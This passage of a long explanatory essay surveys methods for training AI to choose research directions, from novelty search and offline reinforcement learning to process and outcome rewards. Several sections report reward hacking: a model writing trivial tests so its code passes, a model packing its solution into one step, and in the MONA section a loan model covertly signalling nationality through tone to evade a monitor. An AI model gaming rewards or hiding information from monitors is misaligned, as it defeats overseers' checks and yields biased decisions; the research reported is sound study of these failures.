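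With the filter, the winning methods' surprise scores rose from 39 to 64 for sycophancy (agreeing with users who are wrong) and from 42 to 66 for power seeking. On the benchmarks that the agents were optimizing, the best method for sycophancy closed 34% of the gap to a perfect score with the filter, up from 23% without it, while the best method for power seeking closed 41% either way. Chen and colleagues then tested the methods in simulated conversations that the agents had not optimized for. The novel method did much better than the ordinary one on power seeking, but on sycophancy it did worse and barely improved on the untrained model. With one filtered search per fault, it is hard to tell how much of this is luck, but the sycophancy result shows that a gain on the target score can hide a loss in quality. A policy can also earn a novelty bonus for ideas that merely look unusual.

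### Searching where scientists don't look

Giving a bonus for surprise requires estimating what would surprise scientists. Sourati and Evans (2021), in *Accelerating science with human versus alien artificial intelligences*, suggested estimating where researchers will look and then searching elsewhere. They developed the method in a later version, *Accelerating science with human-aware artificial intelligence* (2023).

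The first step is to forecast what scientists will discover. Earlier models predicted new materials from the text of papers alone. Sourati and Evans also took account of the scientists, because people tend to find connections close to what they and their colleagues already know. If many battery researchers have also worked on polymers, they can easily think of a polymer electrolyte, but a good ceramic one may go untried for decades if hardly anyone has worked on both batteries and that ceramic. Sourati and Evans's forecasts of future discoveries were about twice as precise as those from a replication of a prominent model trained on millions of materials science abstracts. If the older model had got 10 of its 50 predictions right, theirs would have got about 20.

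The second step reverses the preference, so the model looks for promising hypotheses that researchers are unlikely to reach. In the simplified version below, which uses invented scores, each direction's score is its plausibility minus a weight times its availability to researchers.

| Direction | Plausibility | Availability | Score at weight 0 | Score at weight 0.5 | Score at weight 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
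| Liquid (A) | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.90 | 0.45 | −6.30 |
| Polymer (B) | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.80 | 0.55 | −3.20 |
| Ceramic (C) | 0.7 | 0.1 | 0.70 | 0.65 | −0.10 |
| Candle wax | 0.1 | 0.0 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.10 |

If the method ignores availability, it favours the liquid. A moderate penalty on availability favours the ceramic, and a very large one favours candle wax, which researchers have good reason not to study. The method therefore depends on the plausibility score being accurate where researchers have published least.

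The doubled precision supports only the forecasting step. Later papers can confirm a forecast of what scientists will do, but they are a poor test of hypotheses selected because scientists won't pursue them. Checking those hypotheses takes calculation or experiment. Researchers also often drop a direction without publishing the failure, so a model with access only to publications can't easily distinguish abandoned directions from ones nobody considered.

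*The Alien Space of Science* (2026) extends the idea from materials to research directions in general. It breaks directions into small conceptual parts and trains two models. One learns which combinations of parts make a coherent direction, and the other estimates how available each combination is, meaning how well placed existing research communities are to produce it. The system then samples directions with high coherence and low availability. The paper contrasts these with ordinary language-model ideas, which are often coherent but available, and with random combinations, which can be unavailable but incoherent.

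This addresses the rare kind of blind spot well, because researchers are inconsistent about combining familiar parts in unfamiliar ways. It helps less with missing ideas, because recombining existing concepts can't produce a direction that needs a concept nobody has written about yet.

### Anthropic's automated researchers and 28 people

Chen and colleagues' main experiment compared the agents' methods with ideas from people. For each of ten faults in language models, such as deception or giving in to harmful requests, five agents worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. They read the literature, proposed a training method, ran it on a small model for about 30 minutes, saw the score and repeated the process. They typically tried about 150 methods per fault.

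Twenty-eight researchers, with an average of 2.5 years in AI safety, wrote 30 ideas covering seven of the faults, with up to eight hours for each idea. Chen and colleagues implemented each idea and trained it three times, but the researchers never saw a score and couldn't revise their ideas. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven faults, after 6.4 hours on average.

Chen and colleagues caution that this isn't a direct comparison, and a simple calculation supports them. If the agents and the people had drawn their ideas from the same pool, the best of the agents' 163 methods for deception would still have beaten the best of six human ideas 96% of the time. The same calculation for each fault gives the agents a 77% chance of winning all seven with no advantage in judgment. The real methods weren't independent draws, since the agents learned from each score, but that is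 an advantage of feedback rather than judgment. Anthropic's summary compares the agents' 85% for deception with the people's 20%, but the first figure averages the best method from each of several runs, while the second averages all six human ideas.

The agents mostly converged on published techniques, and they didn't win by exploring where experts wouldn't. For sycophancy, 98% of their methods trained the model on its own non-sycophantic answers. For power seeking, 95% used one family of methods that trains on preferred and rejected answers. Claude models rated the human ideas as more surprising (42 out of 100) than the agents' typical ideas (33) or their winning methods (36). The breadth of the agents' search didn't correlate with their results.

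Giving the agents a human idea to start from didn't help either. Thirty runs that began with one did about as well as thirty that didn't. In a test on harmful requests, Chen and colleagues gave five agents five different human ideas. This made the early search more varied, but the advantage disappeared within about 20 methods as the agents drifted into the same family of techniques. Expert judgment may still have helped all the runs, because they all read the same literature first. In a single test on sycophancy, removing that reading cut the share of the gap closed from 29.4% to 20.7%.

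The agents had abundant feedback. They tried 150 methods in at most 48 hours, an average of at least three an hour, so beating the best human idea took them roughly 20 attempts or more. The experiment wasn't designed to measure how the agents' first idea compares with a person's, which would matter to a laboratory that can make only one attempt.

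## Learning from logged research records

A laboratory that can run few new projects may still have decades of records from old ones. Offline reinforcement learning, also called batch reinforcement learning, is a way to learn a better policy from a fixed record of past decisions and their results, without new trials. Unlike imitation, it uses the results as well as the decisions.

Each entry in a research log would record what the laboratory knew when it chose a project, which project it chose, the result, and what it knew afterwards. The pairs of competing methods and papers used to train the idea-judging models include results, but little about what the researchers knew when they chose their projects. The policy that produced a record is called its behaviour policy, which in research is roughly the expert prior.

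Most offline methods learn a value Q(s, a), the total reward to expect from choosing a in state s and then following the policy. For a single project, that is its chance of success. When one project leads to another, training moves Q(s, a) toward

r + γ Q(s′, π(s′)),

where r is the immediate result, s′ is the next state and γ, slightly below one, discounts later rewards.

### Why untried options look too good

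Suppose the battery laboratory's files show that the liquid electrolyte succeeds 20% of the time and the polymer 30%. Ten other materials are untried, and each would in fact succeed 20% of the time. A value network has to estimate their values from similar materials. Suppose its estimates are right on average, with random errors that have a standard deviation of 0.15.

Suppose a polymer succeeds 30% of the time and ten untried materials would each succeed 20% of the time. If the highest of the ten guesses for the untried materials averages 43%, a policy that picks the highest value drops the polymer for an untried material, and its success rate falls from 30% to 20%. With a hundred untried materials, the highest guess averages 58%, so a longer list makes the mistake more likely even though the materials are no worse. The error also affects the values of earlier steps. If a pilot project leads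 to a state in which the overrated material is available, the pilot's estimated value rises too.

In ordinary reinforcement learning, the laboratory would try the material, see it fail and lower the estimate. Fujimoto, Meger and Precup (2018), in *Off-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning without Exploration*, call the problem extrapolation error and point out that nothing corrects it when no new data arrive. They trained one program to make a simulated one-legged robot hop, and used the same algorithm to train a second on the experience the first was collecting. The second did much worse in every run. When they supplied an expert's data instead, the algorithm overestimated the value of actions the expert would not have taken, soon chose them, and failed to learn. *Benchmarking Batch Deep Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (2019) reports that on several Atari games, standard algorithms also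 performed worse than the policy that had collected the data.

### Keeping the policy near the record

Fujimoto and colleagues' remedy was to choose only among actions like those in the record. In batch-constrained Q-learning (BCQ), one network learns to imitate the recorded actions and proposes n candidates. A second network may adjust each candidate by at most Φ, and the policy takes the one with the highest estimated value. With n = 1 and Φ = 0, this is imitation. As both grow, it approaches choosing the action with the highest estimated value from all possible actions. The battery laboratory's policy would choose among the directions on file and ignore the ten untried materials.

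BCQ matched or beat the policy that collected the data on all four kinds of dataset that Fujimoto and colleagues tried. One dataset came from an expert that acted at random 30% of the time, and BCQ did far better than that expert. Plain imitation did best on clean expert data.

Fujimoto and Gu (2021), in *A Minimalist Approach to Offline Reinforcement Learning*, looked for the smallest change that would work. They took TD3, an algorithm for actions that are quantities, such as the force of a motor, and added an imitation term. Their method, TD3+BC, chooses the policy that maximises the average, over the record, of

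λ Q(s, π(s)) − (π(s) − a)².

The first term favours actions with high estimated value, and the second penalises squared distance from the recorded action a. Since λ multiplies the value term, a larger λ gives the penalty less influence, the opposite effect of a larger β. Fujimoto and Gu set λ to α divided by the average absolute value of Q over the record, with α = 2.5.

Suppose the action is the temperature at which the laboratory fires its ceramic, on a scale from −1 to 1. The recorded temperature is 0, the average value is 1, and the network estimates that each unit of temperature adds 0.2. The policy then maximises 0.5x − x² and moves to x = 0.25. At α = 1 it moves to 0.1, and at α = 4 to 0.4. If the laboratory doubled all its scores, λ would halve and the policy would choose the same temperature, whereas a fixed β would have to be reset.

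Fujimoto and Gu tested the method on fifteen datasets of simulated robot movement, scoring random behaviour as 0 and an expert as 100. TD3+BC averaged 65 and imitation averaged 40. Values of α from 2 to 3 worked about equally well, and performance fell on some tasks at 1 and at 4. But the trained policies were unstable, as were those from every other offline method they examined. The same policy could do well in one attempt and badly in the next, and the result depended on exactly when training stopped. This is a problem for a laboratory choosing one two-year project, because it can't average the results of many attempts.

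Kumar, Zhou and colleagues (2020), in *Conservative Q-Learning for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, corrected the values instead of restricting the policy. Their method, CQL, fits the recorded results while pushing down the values of actions the policy favours and pushing up the values of actions in the record. For a single decision, the value settles at

Q(a) = average recorded result − α ( π(a)/p(a) − 1 ),

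where p(a) is how often the record contains a and α sets the degree of pessimism. Say the record contains the ceramic 5% of the time. At α = 0.05, a policy that chooses it for half of all projects lowers its value by 0.45, and a policy that chooses it 10% of the time lowers it by only 0.05. With a large enough α, the policy's estimated value is very unlikely to exceed its true value.

CQL's correction grows with the ratio π(a)/p(a), while a KL penalty grows with the ratio's logarithm, so CQL penalizes actions that are very rare in the record far more heavily. If the ceramic appeared in one of a million recorded projects and the policy chose it half the time, CQL would lower its estimated value by about 500,000α, while the logarithm would be only about 13.

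The α needed to guarantee a cautious estimate shrinks as the record grows, so caution can depend on the amount of evidence, whereas a fixed β stays the same. In a simplified version, the laboratory subtracts 1/√n from the success rate of a direction it has tried n times, which serves the same purpose as adding imaginary trials. A ceramic that succeeded in its only trial then scores 0, and one with 30 successes in 50 trials scores 0.46.

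Researchers now use these methods mainly as baselines or as parts of newer methods. *Revisiting the Minimalist Approach to Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2023) added later design choices to TD3+BC, and *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) still presents the original as a simple and strong baseline. Many newer policies are flow models, which turn random noise into an action and can keep several distinct good options instead of averaging them. *Flow Actor-Critic for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) combines a flow policy with a penalty on values and a term that keeps the policy near the data.

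Pessimism can also go too far. In *Peng's Q(λ) for Conservative Value Estimation in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Kim and Oh (2026) reduce the excess by learning from longer stretches of recorded experience. *What Does Flow Matching Bring To TD Learning?* (2026) describes D4RL, the benchmark behind the TD3+BC figures, as saturated since 2024 and uses a harder suite, OGBench. Both benchmarks consist largely of simulated movement and robot control, so rankings on them are weak evidence of which method would suit research records.

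### When results add something to imitation

*When Should We Prefer Offline Reinforcement Learning Over Behavioral Cloning?* (Kumar, Hong and colleagues, 2022) compares the two approaches in theory and in experiments. The analysis uses a coverage coefficient, C*, which is the largest ratio, across all states and choices, of how often the best policy makes a choice in a state to how often the record contains it. Data from the best policy have C* = 1. In the battery laboratory, the best policy always picks the ceramic and the record contains it 5% of the time, so C* is 20.

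At C* = 1, offline reinforcement learning can't improve on imitation without further assumptions, because the remaining errors come from situations the record doesn't cover. Above 1, the bound on imitation's shortfall includes a term, (C* − 1)H/2, that more data don't reduce. H measures how many steps ahead a decision matters. The bound for offline reinforcement learning shrinks as the record grows. In the battery example, imitating 1,000 recorded projects gives the same 24.5% success rate as imitating 40. But 1,000 projects would include about 50 that used the ceramic, enough to show that it works best, while 40 would include about two.

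Learning from results should have the greatest advantage over imitation when decisions form long chains and the record is imperfect but includes the good choices. On three robot-grasping tasks, imitation of expert data succeeded 14.5% to 33.2% of the time. Conservative Q-learning (CQL), which learns from results, succeeded 85.7% to 92.4% of the time with the same amount of noisier data that included failed attempts. With only the expert data, CQL succeeded 23.5% to 51.9% of the time after careful tuning, and before tuning it did worse than imitation on two of the three tasks. Most of the gain therefore came from having failures to learn from. On four tasks that people had demonstrated with a robot hand, tuned CQL and imitation performed about equally well.

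Research records meet some of the conditions that favour offline reinforcement learning.

| Condition | Research records |
|---|---|
| Decisions form long chains | Often, though papers seldom make clear which project led to which |
| A few decisions matter far more than the rest | Plausible, since choosing the ceramic matters more than the order of routine tests |
| The starting point differs from those in the record | Nearly always, because knowledge has moved on, perhaps too far for the record to help |
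| Failed attempts contain useful parts | Yes, as when one laboratory makes a good ceramic film and another builds a good cell around a bad film |
| The record includes the best choices | Not where experts have a blind spot |
| The record includes failures | Rarely, if it consists of publications |

### What research records leave out

Projects that nobody chose have no results, which limits testing as well as training. *When Can a Learned Design Surrogate Be Trusted* (2026) replaces the laboratory with six public tables of results from microfluidics, the handling of tiny volumes of liquid. A program proposes an experiment and looks up the result. It can only propose conditions that somebody recorded, so this kind of replay can't reward a model for proposing something new.

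Unpublished failures distort the values of projects that people did choose. Suppose laboratories have run 1,000 battery projects in the usual proportions.

| | Liquid (A) | Polymer (B) | Ceramic (C) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Projects | 700 | 250 | 50 |
| Successes | 140 | 75 | 30 |
| True success rate | 20% | 30% | 60% |
| Published rate, if one failure in ten appears | 71% | 81% | 94% |
| Published rate, if one in twenty appears for A, one in ten for B and half for C | 83% | 81% | 75% |

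If every field hides the same share of its failures, the ranking of directions by success rate stays the same, but the gaps between them shrink. If ceramic researchers report more of their failures than the others do, ceramics, the best direction, looks the worst. If no field reports any failures, every success rate is 100% and the directions differ only in their number of successes. Training on those counts amounts to one round of imitating successful projects, which leaves the liquid electrolyte as the favourite.

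Chemists are well aware that failed reactions often go unpublished. *Boosting Computational Catalysis and Chemical Reactivity with Artificial Intelligence* urges them to publish these failures and suggests that electronic laboratory notebooks could help. *Enhancing chemical synthesis* cites a warning that models trained only on successes may propose unrealistic routes to a molecule. *Yield Prediction of Organic Reactions in Biased Data Sets via Positive-Unlabeled Learning* (2026) presents a partial solution, which treats reported high-yield reactions as successes and all unreported reactions as unlabelled, then adds likely failures to balance the data. This significantly improved predictions in tests that simulated publication bias on complete datasets. In real records, though, the method could mistake a good reaction that nobody has tried for a failure.

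The record also seldom contains the probability with which researchers made each choice. That probability matters for importance weighting, the standard way to estimate how a different policy would have done. With N recorded projects, the estimate is

(1/N) Σ [ π(aᵢ)/p(aᵢ) ] rᵢ,

where rᵢ is the result of project i, p(aᵢ) is the probability with which the laboratory chose it, and π(aᵢ) is the new policy's probability of choosing it. The weights correct for the fact that the record contains too many of some choices and too few of others.

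Suppose the laboratory picked the ceramic for each project with a probability of 1% and wants to estimate the success rate of a policy that always picks it. Each ceramic project gets a weight of 100 and every other project a weight of zero. With 40 projects, there is a 67% chance that none used the ceramic, which makes the estimate zero. If exactly one did and it succeeded, the estimate is 100/40, a success rate of 250%.

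Over many possible records, the estimate averages the true 60%, but its standard deviation for a single record is about 122 percentage points. Reducing that to 10 points would take about 6,000 projects. Dividing by the sum of the weights instead of N keeps the estimate between 0% and 100%, and about 2,400 projects are then enough to reach 10 points, because about 24 of them would use the ceramic. With only one ceramic project, the estimate is still either 0% or 100%.

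Fujimoto and colleagues note that importance weighting may be unusable on a fixed record because it requires the probabilities with which the recorded choices were originally made. The laboratory could estimate these by polling colleagues, which makes the expert prior useful even when no penalty keeps the policy close to it. If a choice's true probability was 2% and the poll suggests 1%, that choice's contribution to the unnormalised estimate doubles.

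A poll also leaves out the reasons behind a choice. The few laboratories that chose the ceramic may have owned better furnaces, in which case their success rate would be higher than other laboratories could expect. Choosing a small share of projects by lottery, and recording the odds, would avoid both problems for those projects. A funder with thousands of grants could learn something from this, but a laboratory with 40 projects would learn very little about its rarest choices.

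### Learning from failed reactions

Toniato, Vaucher and colleagues (2025), in *Negative chemical data boosts language models in reaction outcome prediction*, measured how much data on failed reactions helps a model when successful examples are scarce. They started with a language model trained to predict the products of chemical reactions from 396,145 reactions in US patents, which mostly report successes. They then specialised it on reactions in which a halogen, such as bromine, attaches to a ring-shaped molecule and can end up in the wrong position.

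Toniato and colleagues used two versions of the training data, one with 220 correct and 748 incorrect reactions and the other with the same incorrect reactions but only 22 correct ones. Their comparison method, ordinary fine-tuning, used only the correct reactions. They also trained a simple classifier on both correct and incorrect reactions to serve as a reward model. They then used reinforcement learning, without running any new reactions, to train the language model to predict products that the classifier accepted, with the patent-trained model as the reference policy.

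| Correct reactions in training | Imitation of successes | Reinforcement learning with failures |
|---|---|---|
| 220 | 68.5% | 63.2% |
| 22 | 54.9% | 58.6% |

The figures are accuracies on held-out reactions, averaged over five ways of splitting the data. With 22 successes, imitation didn't improve on the starting model, while using the failures gained 3.6 points, about six reactions out of 164. With 220 successes, imitation was better than using the failures by more than 3.6 points. Research judgment looks more like the case with 22 successes, since successes are rare and failures common. But the gain from using failures is small, and in one of the five splits the classifier was poor and both methods did badly.

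These failures were also unusually informative. Toniato and colleagues generated them by moving the halogen to a wrong position, so each one was a near miss of a known correct answer. When a research project fails, the record seldom shows what the right project would have been.

They repeated the test on real results from high-throughput experimentation, in which chemists run many small reactions under systematically varied conditions. They counted any yield above 1% as a success and fine-tuned the model on the new data before reinforcement learning, so this tested imitation followed by learning from results. With few successes, accuracy was 64.4% with reinforcement learning and 61.0% without it on the reactions they had also used to choose settings. On separate test reactions, where a prediction counted as correct if the right product was among the model's top ten, the scores were 44.1%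 and 42.7%.

Larger records of this type can teach a model to choose better than specialists. *Scaling High-Throughput Experimentation Unlocks Robust Reaction-Outcome Prediction* trained models on up to 100,000 reactions of one class. In a contest to pick promising Suzuki couplings, a common way of joining two carbon fragments, 87.1% of the models' picks worked when the models were set to find half of all the successes, compared with 60.8% for PhD-level chemists. Judging a familiar type of reaction is a much narrower task than choosing a research direction.

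### Logs of machine-learning experiments

Automated machine-learning research could produce far better records than journals do, because a program can save every run, but reporting only the best score loses this advantage. In *Evaluating Governed LLM-Driven ML Experimentation*, Wong (2026) built a system in which a separate control program, rather than the language model proposing the experiments, writes one permanent entry per trial. The entries for 1,445 trials on six tasks showed problems that a final score would hide, including one configuration in which all 120 trials failed.

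*rTaste* (2026) removes another kind of selection. Six language models each read a recent paper, proposed small follow-up experiments, forecast the results and ranked the proposals. A separate program then attempted every experiment regardless of rank, so the rankings can't have affected which experiments have results. The labels are the weak point because models also judged whether the experiments were sound and valuable.

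The evidence that such logs can teach judgment is promising but indirect. *Reading the Tea Leaves, Again* (2026) fine-tuned a 9-billion-parameter model on public training runs. The model matched the best large language model at forecasting a run's loss, the error that training reduces, but did worse at forecasting rewards. Showing a model related runs in its prompt cut the forecasting error on loss curves by 39%. However, forecasting a run that has already begun is easier than deciding which run to start. For a single run by a research agent, no forecast was more accurate than using the run's latest score as the prediction.

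Other systems let the model read the record instead of training on it. *AutoScientists* (2026) keeps a registry of dead ends that lists each direction tried, the change in performance and the reason for dropping it. *LabBook* (2026) keeps a full log and a running summary of what worked and what failed. By contrast, *BioAgent* (2026), which trains laboratory robots, updates its policies only from verified runs and stores failures separately for diagnosis. This is a form of filtered imitation, which Kumar and colleagues argue performs worse than full offline reinforcement learning when the record is noisy but includes the good choices.

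A log can also show where a new experiment is most needed. Wei, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Experimental Experience Modeling for Autonomous Research*, extract lessons from earlier experiments and run a small pilot only when those lessons don't settle a decision. They report better research performance with less use of the model. The battery laboratory's 40 old projects probably include none with ceramic. If so, no weighting of them can show ceramic's value, but a few two-week ceramic pilots could begin to.

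## Rating the research process or rewarding its results

A process rating is a score that an expert gives to a research step or plan before seeing the result, or regardless of it. An outcome reward can be given only after somebody has carried out the plan. An experienced colleague could read and rate ten plans in an afternoon, whereas even a two-week pilot tests only one.

A process rating also differs from imitation because it judges what the model proposed instead of copying what the expert did. Only one of the battery laboratory's twenty colleagues chose the ceramic, so imitation gives it a probability of 5%. Some of the other nineteen might still give a well-argued ceramic plan a high score, because it is easier to recognise a good plan than to think of one. Ratings can therefore help when a good idea never occurred to the experts, but they help much less when the experts considered the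 idea and wrongly dismissed it.

A colleague who gives a plan eight out of ten is forecasting that it will probably work, or at least teach the lab something. The scores that Gu and colleagues collected from two PhD researchers were also forecasts, since nobody had tried the ideas. Such forecasts can be poor. In Wen and colleagues' test, the experts' majority vote did no better than chance. Researchers may be better at spotting a missing control than at predicting which idea will do best, but that test didn't measure this.

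### Right answers for wrong reasons

Most of the evidence on process ratings comes from mathematics, where outcomes are easy to check. In *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback*, Uesato, Kushman and colleagues (2022) compared the two kinds of feedback on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems. They tested a 70-billion-parameter model on 1,319 problems.

For outcome feedback, they used a STaR-style loop that checked only the final answers. For process feedback, they either had the model imitate solutions written by people or asked people to mark the first major mistake in 1,560 of the model's own solutions. They count imitation as process feedback because it covers every step. They also trained reward models on each kind of label and used them to choose among 96 attempts at each problem or to select solutions for further training.

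| Training | Wrong final answers | Right answers with faulty reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Outcome loop alone | 23.5% | 19.8% |
| Imitation alone | 22.3% | 11.4% |
| Outcome loop, with an outcome reward model choosing | 16.6% | 12.4% |
| Imitation, with an outcome reward model choosing | 14.8% | 4.4% |
| Imitation, with a process reward model choosing | 14.1% | 3.5% |
| Imitation, then reinforcement learning on the outcome reward model | 12.7% | 3.4% |
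| Imitation, then reinforcement learning on the process reward model | 12.9% | 3.8% |

The first two rows have nearly the same share of wrong answers, and the outcome loop needed far less human effort, a few tokens per problem instead of hundreds. But a much larger share of its correct answers came with faulty reasoning. The differences among the last few rows are too small to interpret, because human raters checked only 200 solutions per model and often disagreed. The model with 3.4% faulty reasoning would have 0% if a mistake counted only when both raters saw it, and 6.8% if one rater were enough.

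The outcome reward model was trained only on whether final answers were right, yet its scores for individual steps surprisingly matched the human marks more often (85%) than its own training labels (77%). Uesato and colleagues suspect that recognising a sound step is easier for a model than working out the answer. They warn against generalising beyond maths problems, where a mistake rarely leads to the right answer. In research, a flawed method can often still give the desired result. For example, an experiment with no control group may well produce a positive result, so a reward model trained on positive results would be less likely to learn that controls matter.

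### Rating 800,000 steps

Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023), in *Let's Verify Step by Step*, used harder problems, a stronger model and far more human feedback. They paid people to label each step of a solution as positive, negative or neutral, and collected 800,000 labels on 75,000 solutions to competition problems from the MATH dataset. To get the most from each label, they chose solutions that their current reward model rated highly but that ended in a wrong answer, since each had to contain a mistake the reward model had missed.

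Their process reward model estimates the chance that each step is correct and multiplies the estimates. A ten-step solution with a 95% chance at every step scores 0.60, and a single doubtful step lowers the score of the whole solution. Choosing the highest-scoring of many attempts by a version of GPT-4 gave the right answer on 78.2% of 500 test problems. On 234 newer questions in chemistry, physics and mathematics, the process model's choices were right 72.9% of the time, compared with 63.8% for the outcome model's choices and 61.3% for the most common answer.

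The two large reward models had learned from different solutions, so Lightman and colleagues also ran a controlled comparison on smaller models, using labels from the large process model instead of from people. The smaller models trained on process labels did better than those trained on outcome labels at every amount of data.

The study deliberately did not train the model that wrote the solutions, and its result shows that step ratings help choose among attempts a model has already made. Reinforcement learning isn't limited to a fixed set of attempts, as best-of-n selection is, so a policy trained on the ratings has far more room to find answers that the rating model overrates.

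### Why reasoning models came to learn from outcomes

While developing R1, DeepSeek tried process reward models, which score each reasoning step, and gave them up. *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026) lists the reasons from DeepSeek's 2025 report. In general reasoning, it is hard to define a step or judge whether an intermediate step is correct. Using a process reward model also "inevitably leads to reward hacking", and developers have to keep retraining it. DeepSeek distrusted learned reward models for final answers too, so it used fixed rules to reward R1-Zero. It also tried a tree search, which failed partly because the model that scored unfinished solutions was hard to train.

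DeepSeek dropped its attempt at scoring steps early, so "inevitably" is a strong word. But it lost little by dropping step scores, because it was training mainly on problems with checkable answers, where a program could give 1 for a correct solution and 0 otherwise, as Science News describes in *A look under the hood of DeepSeek's AI models*. Other developers had the same option, and a researcher quoted in Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper* (2025) calls R1 "quite influential". This reason for preferring outcomes is much weaker for a battery laboratory, which can't check a plan in a second.

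*Stop Summation* (2025) attributes some of the gaming to how training adds up the step scores. Reinforcement learning usually credits a step with the sum of the rewards that follow it. Suppose a plan has three steps that score 0.9, 0.2 and 0.9, for a total of 2.0. Adding two harmless steps that score 0.9 each raises the total to 3.8, although the weak step hasn't improved. The paper proposes replacing the sum with the minimum, which stays at 0.2 until the model repairs the weak step.

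Changing the sum doesn't close every loophole. In one run recorded in *Logs of PURE*, the training records from that project, the baseline favoured answers with fewer steps, so the model learned to put its whole solution into a single, extremely long step.

### Process ratings in 2026

Many researchers now use step scores to support another reward instead of replacing it. Step scores help identify which part of an answer deserves credit, but *VeriGate* (2026) warns against using them as the main reward, because a policy can exploit the rating model's consistent errors. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Save the Good Prefix* that the scores are also often noisy. Outcome rewards, however, give no credit for the correct part of a failed solution. For tasks that a computer can check, *Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) replaces the rating model with a program that tests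 each step against a declared specification.

That remedy is not available for most research plans. According to *PRO-Step* (2026), work on process reward models still concentrates on formal reasoning, where logic settles whether a step is correct. Even there, *Step-Wise Formal Verification for LLM-Based Mathematical Problem Solving* (2025) cites findings that the models typically fail on problems harder than the standard school and competition sets, and do worse than ordinary language models asked to criticise each step. Researchers have nonetheless begun to develop process reward models for the sciences. *BioPRM* (2026) judges each annotated step of a biological protocol and the protocol as a whole, and cites similar models for science and medicine.

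### MONA and the overseer's approval

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, use process ratings for another purpose, which is to stop a model from learning plans that nobody understands. MONA stands for Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval. Ordinary reinforcement learning rewards each action for everything that follows from it, so the model chooses the action a that maximises

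r(s, a) + expected later rewards.

MONA drops the later rewards and adds an overseer's estimate of how useful the action will be for the rest of the task:

r(s, a) + approval(s, a).

The model can still learn to prepare for later steps, but only in ways that the overseer approves of in advance.

Suppose a model first chooses an endurance test for a battery cell and then builds a cell to pass it. Experts rate a test of 1,000 cycles at 0.9, and the cell passes it 30% of the time. They rate a test of 100 cycles at 0.8, and the cell passes it 95% of the time. Ordinary reinforcement learning adds the rewards from the two stages, which average 1.20 in total for the long test and 1.75 for the short one, so the model learns to set itself an easy test. MONA rewards the choice of test only by its rating, so the model learns to choose the long test. If the experts had missed the difference and rated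 both tests at 0.9, MONA would favour neither, while ordinary training would still favour the short one.

In the first MONA experiment, a Gemini 1.5 Flash model wrote ten tests for a programming task and then wrote code that had to pass them. A language model rated the tests for correctness but not for how much of the task they covered. With ordinary reinforcement learning, the model wrote correct but trivial tests. Its measured reward was high, but its code did badly on a separate set of proper tests. With MONA, the measured reward was lower and the code was better, although the tests were rated the same way in both cases.

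In the second experiment, the model rewrote a loan application without the applicant's nationality, then decided on the loan from the rewritten text alone. Farquhar and colleagues built the data so that nationality predicted the correct decision perfectly and cash flow predicted it 70% of the time. A monitor penalised any mention of nationality. The ordinarily trained model avoided the penalty and still scored higher than it could have without knowing the nationality. It had learned to convey nationality through tone, for instance by describing an English applicant's finances more doubtfully than a Welsh applicant's identical ones. The MONA model scored about as well as an honest model could, and changing the nationality didn't affect its decisions.

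MONA doesn't stop cheating within a single step, such as writing code that recognises the tests and prints the expected outputs. It also depends on keeping results out of the approval. In one version, Farquhar and colleagues let a frozen copy of the model finish the loan task and used its result as the approval for the first step. The model soon learned to hint at nationality again.

Farquhar and colleagues accept that a MONA model will almost by definition earn less measured reward. They think it would be difficult, perhaps impossible, for such a model to learn AlphaGo's move 37, because human experts didn't see the point of the move in advance. In January 2025 they judged MONA unnecessary for the systems of that time and proposed it for much more capable ones.

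This would be a serious drawback for training research judgment. If the overseers think ceramics are a dead end, they give low approval to choosing the ceramic, and a ceramic project's success two years later doesn't raise the reward for that choice until they change their minds. Farquhar and colleagues allow approval to come from slow, expensive methods such as prediction markets or whole research projects, so the forecast need not be one person's hunch.

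### Rewarding similarity to an expert's steps

Deng, Hsu and colleagues (2025), in *Supervised Reinforcement Learning*, use a reward that falls between rating and imitation. They split each expert solution into steps, show the model the problem and the steps so far, and ask for the next one. The model writes its own reasoning, which is not rewarded, and then gives a step. The reward is the similarity between that step and the expert's, 2M/T, where M is the number of matching elements and T is the total number in both texts. They then train the model on these rewards with GRPO.

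If the elements are words and the expert's step is "test the ceramic cell for 500 cycles", the model scores 0.86 for "test the ceramic cell for 50 cycles" but 0.31 for "cycle the ceramic until it fails", which is the more demanding test. The reward measures agreement in wording, so a good step can score low because the expert would have phrased it differently or wouldn't have taken it.

Rating the process provides a signal where outcomes give none. Deng and colleagues trained a Qwen model with 7 billion parameters on 1,000 difficult maths problems, using another model, DeepSeek R1, as the expert. They measured the trained model's average score across four competition-level benchmarks.

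| Training | Average score |
|---|---|
| None | 24.6 |
| Imitation of R1's full reasoning | 16.6 |
| Outcome rewards | 24.5 |
| Imitation of R1's final solutions, then outcome rewards | 17.4 |
| Similarity rewards | 27.6 |
| Similarity rewards, then outcome rewards | 28.3 |

Here a little expert guidance followed by outcome rewards worked best, and plain imitation did lasting damage. The gain depends on a filter that discards problems on which all the model's attempts score about the same. Without it, similarity rewards reached only 24.7, no better than the untrained model. On a test of repairing real software, similarity training raised the share of problems fixed from 5.8% to 14.8% when the model was told which files to edit. Deng and colleagues expect the method to work less well on tasks that need holistic intuition, and choosing a research direction largely fits that description.

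### Training research planners on rubrics

The scheme closest to research comes from *Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards* (Goel, Hazra and colleagues, 2025), which trained a model to write research plans. A language model read published papers and extracted from each a research goal and ten requirements for a good plan. The planner saw only the goal. A frozen copy of the planner from before this training graded each plan against the requirements and seven general guidelines, such as justifying the approach and avoiding waste. The reward was the share of requirements met, minus one point if the plan exceeded 750 words or broke the format. Training used GRPO with no KL penalty.

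In the main test, 25 machine-learning researchers compared plans from the trained and untrained versions of a 30-billion-parameter Qwen model on 100 goals, with three researchers per goal. They preferred the trained model's plan 70% of the time and judged it more likely to lead to better results 73.4% of the time. They found its plans less clear to carry out and less feasible, preferring them on these points only 43.7% and 36.4% of the time. Nobody carried out the plans, so this evaluation is also a process rating.

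Experiments on a smaller planner with 4 billion parameters provide evidence about anchor strength. Claude Sonnet 4, a stronger model than the training grader, judged what share of the requirements each version met.

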